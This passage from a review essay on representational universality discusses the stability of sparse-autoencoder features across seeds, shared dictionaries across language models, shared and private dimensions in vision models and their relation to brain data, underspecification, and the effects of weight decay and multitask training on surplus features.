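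| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 2,048 features each | The same | 31% |

The rates also depend on how the autoencoders are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training and less with larger autoencoders. An older design, which penalises the total size of the non-zero numbers instead of fixing how many there are, gave more consistent features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also describes two autoencoders that began with identical weights and differed only in the order of their training data. By this strict test, their overlap fell to 30% during training.

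Much of this instability may not matter. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), individual unstable features rarely reappear with a new seed, but the subspaces they span do. For example, one autoencoder might divide a plane into two perpendicular features, a and b, while another divides it into a + b and a − b. Each new direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the old ones, which just passes a threshold of 0.7 and fails one of 0.9, yet both pairs carry the same information. Li and colleagues found much the same pattern with neurons.

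### One dictionary for several models

A *crosscoder* learns a single list of features for two or more models at once, so the features don't have to be matched afterwards. Each model has its own decoder, which turns the list back into that model's activations. If a feature has a long direction in one model's decoder and one of almost zero length in the other's, it appears to belong only to the first model.

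The number of private features that a crosscoder finds depends partly on its training objective, which can bias the count in either direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that the usual objective favours shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the error more than one that helps with a single model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that one common sparsity penalty can make shared features look as if they belong to one model.

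In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give each model its own encoder as well, so that the shared list can be used with a single model. They trained SharedSAE on four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. A separate autoencoder for each model explained an average of 83.1% of the variance in its activations. The shared list explained 80.3%, or 96.6% as much. When each model's encoder separately selected 128 features for the same text, all four selections had an average of 59 features in common.

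This is a much larger shared core than the match rates between separate autoencoders suggest. But training rewarded the encoders for agreeing, and Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a list can be learned for these models. Their test on new models is harder to dismiss. They kept the list fixed and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer, did slightly better with the existing list than with its own autoencoder.

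The four models could still have private features. The shared list leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and separate autoencoders don't explain most of that either. The models also use the shared features somewhat differently. Between models, scores for how a feature responds to inputs had an average correlation of 0.52, and scores for how it affects the output had an average correlation of 0.48.

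### How much of a vision model is private?

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models using 22,248 pictures of objects. For each model, they tabulated how similarly it represented each pair of pictures, then broke the table down into 50 dimensions. A dimension might have high values for pictures of food or for red things. For each dimension, they found the closest match in every other model and averaged how well the dimensions matched, after correcting for chance. This universality score would be 1 for a dimension that every model has and 0 for one that matches others only by chance.

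The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Breaking down the same model's table a second time gave a median agreement of 0.84, so the method accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it. This control matters because comparisons of autoencoders show that a method's results can differ greatly from one run to the next.

Across all 8,100 dimensions, there was almost no correlation (0.01) between whether a dimension was universal and how much it contributed to the model's geometry. In the CKA formula, the private features are about as strong as the shared ones, so they should lower whole-representation scores considerably.

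People also found the private dimensions much harder to interpret. Mahner and colleagues showed volunteers the 64 pictures that ranked highest on a dimension and asked what they had in common. The volunteers could identify no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped pictures by the kind of object. A dimension that people can't interpret might be useless, might represent something useful that people have no word for, or might mix several features that the method failed to separate.

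Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested how well the activations of other networks could predict each principal component, or dimension, of a network's activations. They tested more than 200,000 dimensions across three groups of networks. The networks in one group differed only in their random initialization, those in another differed in architecture, and those in the third differed in training task. In every group, most dimensions were close to unpredictable, and only a small minority appeared in nearly all the networks.

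These two results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and Bonner kept every principal component, including thousands with very little variance, while Mahner and colleagues kept the 50 dimensions that best accounted for each model's similarities. Counting every component makes private features look more numerous, but many of them are weak, and the universal ones tend to be among the strongest. Chen and Bonner suggest that the private dimensions could be left over from the random starting weights or could reflect strategies that individual networks learned, but their measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

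### Are the shared features the ones that brains have?

Chen and Bonner also tested how well activity in the human visual cortex could predict each dimension, using brain scans of eight people who had all seen the same 872 photographs. The dimensions that networks shared also tended to be the ones the brain data predicted best, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.68 in the three groups of trained networks. This is partly because high-variance components are easier to predict from any data. When the researchers controlled for each component's rank by variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

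They then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and compared its geometry with the brain's again. The match did not get worse, and on average it improved slightly. One possible reason is that features the network doesn't share with the brain lower the score. For example, if a network and a brain share two features and each also has one of its own, all equally strong, their CKA is 0.67. Removing the network's own feature raises it to 0.82. Chen and Bonner used a rank correlation instead of CKA, but unrelated features should lower that too. It may also be that a few strong dimensions determine such scores, so removing the others makes little difference.

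Mahner and colleagues found the same link with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74. They also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The weakest models may account for much of the correlation across models, since the collection includes 25 networks each trained on a single narrow task.

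According to *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), Hosseini and colleagues sorted stimuli by how similarly artificial networks represented them. They found that on stimuli where the networks differed more from one another, the networks also differed more from human brains.

These findings don't prove that a feature must be common among networks to be present in the brain. At CCN (2025), a conference on computational neuroscience, supporters and critics of universal representations debated whether private features are necessarily misaligned with the brain. Chen and Bonner found few dimensions that were specific to one kind of network but strongly brain-like, which suggests that such features are rare in the networks they studied. But universality depends on which networks are compared. As Chen and Bonner point out, if every network in a set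 learned to count red pixels, that feature would be universal but have little to do with the brain. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, because they all received natural images, but those dimensions matched the brain much less well.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Surplus features would be harmless if they never affected what a model does, but test scores alone can't establish whether they do. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts, D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2022 that one training procedure can produce models with equivalent performance on ordinary test data that behave differently under stress tests. They called such a procedure *underspecified*. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) notes that changing only the random seed can cause these differences. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical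 Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats variation between seeds as a separate source of uncertainty when testing whether one model is better than another.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that no small change to an input would alter a network's answer. This rate varied strongly between networks trained from different random seeds. For networks that read handwritten digits, the seeds ranked similarly on a second test set, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For networks that looked for frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so a seed's advantage on one set of pictures poorly predicted its advantage on another.

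Disagreement between seeds can be small. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds of small language models on 3,264 combinations of a grammatical test and a training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and nine out of ten were below about 0.16. The models tended to do poorly on the few tests with larger gaps. This fits the Anna Karenina argument, which implies that models should agree only where they are competent.

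These studies measure behaviour and not representations, so they don't show that surplus features cause the differences. A small example shows how they could. Suppose that a network has to tell zeros from ones, and that in its training data every zero is red and every one is green, as in the coloured digits that Smith and colleagues used. The network has a shape feature s and a colour feature c. Both are +1 for a zero and −1 for a one, and the network's answer is the sign of

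ws + vc

In the training data s always equals c, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same output. Network A uses 0.6 for shape and 0.4 for colour, and network B does the reverse. Their outputs match on every picture from the same source. For a green zero, A's total is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and it classifies the picture as "zero", while B's is −0.2 and it classifies it as "one".

The two networks have identical features, so comparing their representations would not have revealed the difference. The comparison would fail even if A had only the shape feature and B only the colour feature. The two features take the same values on the ordinary pictures, so the CKA between the networks would be 1. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need pictures in which colour and shape disagree. High similarity on ordinary test inputs is therefore weak evidence that two models will agree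 on unusual ones.

### Do weight decay and extra tasks shrink the surplus?

Weight decay should gradually remove a feature that nothing uses, because it multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, the factor is 0.9999, and after 10,000 steps an unused weight has shrunk to 37% of its original size. If a private feature's scale shrinks equally, from 1 to 0.37, the CKA in the example with two shared features rises from 0.67 to 0.99. Without weight decay, the CKA would stay at 0.67.

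But weight decay doesn't remove features just because they are unnecessary. In the example with coloured digits, the penalty on the two readout weights is proportional to w² + v², which is lowest when both are 0.5. The penalty therefore favours using both features, even though one would be enough. With equal weights, the network would score both answers equally for a green zero, so a tiny difference between two training runs could determine which one it gives.

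New training examples can determine what weight decay leaves undetermined. If the network also has to give green zeros a score of +1, then w + v and w − v must both equal 1, so w is 1 and v is 0. Nothing then uses the colour feature, so weight decay can remove it. However, if a second task requires the network to name the colour, the colour feature becomes necessary and moves from the surplus to the shared core.

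If the model doesn't grow, a new task can shrink the surplus in this second way even without removing anything. Suppose a layer has room for d features of equal strength, the tasks require k of them, and private features fill the remaining space. The CKA between two such models is then k/d. With room for 100 features, going from 20 required features to 60 raises CKA from 0.2 to 0.6. If the layer also doubles in size, CKA rises only to 0.3.

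Trained models provide some indirect evidence about both effects. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have larger weights than others in the same layer. They infer that these neurons are important, since weight decay would otherwise have shrunk their weights. But the weights of the other neurons, which make up about 99% of the total in GPT-2 medium, have not shrunk to nothing. Many of these neurons probably do something useful that other networks do with different neurons or combinations of neurons, in which case they are not surplus.

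The evidence on model size is inconsistent. The share of universal neurons was over three times as high in GPT-2 small as in the larger GPT-2 medium, as one would expect if bigger models have more surplus capacity. But in Pythia-160M, which is close to GPT-2 small in size, only 1.26% of neurons were universal. In vision, Mahner and colleagues found no reliable relation between a model's average universality and either its number of parameters or its accuracy on ImageNet.

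Their results suggest that narrow training leaves more private features. The 25 networks that each learned a single visual task, such as removing noise or estimating depth, had average universality scores between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the kind of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. Those trained to recognise objects and scenes scored highest. Among four other networks that differed only in their training pictures, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. This fits the multitask scaling hypothesis, but each score depends on the other models in the collection, most of which learned about everyday objects. A network with an unusual task would therefore score low even if every other network with that task had exactly the same features.
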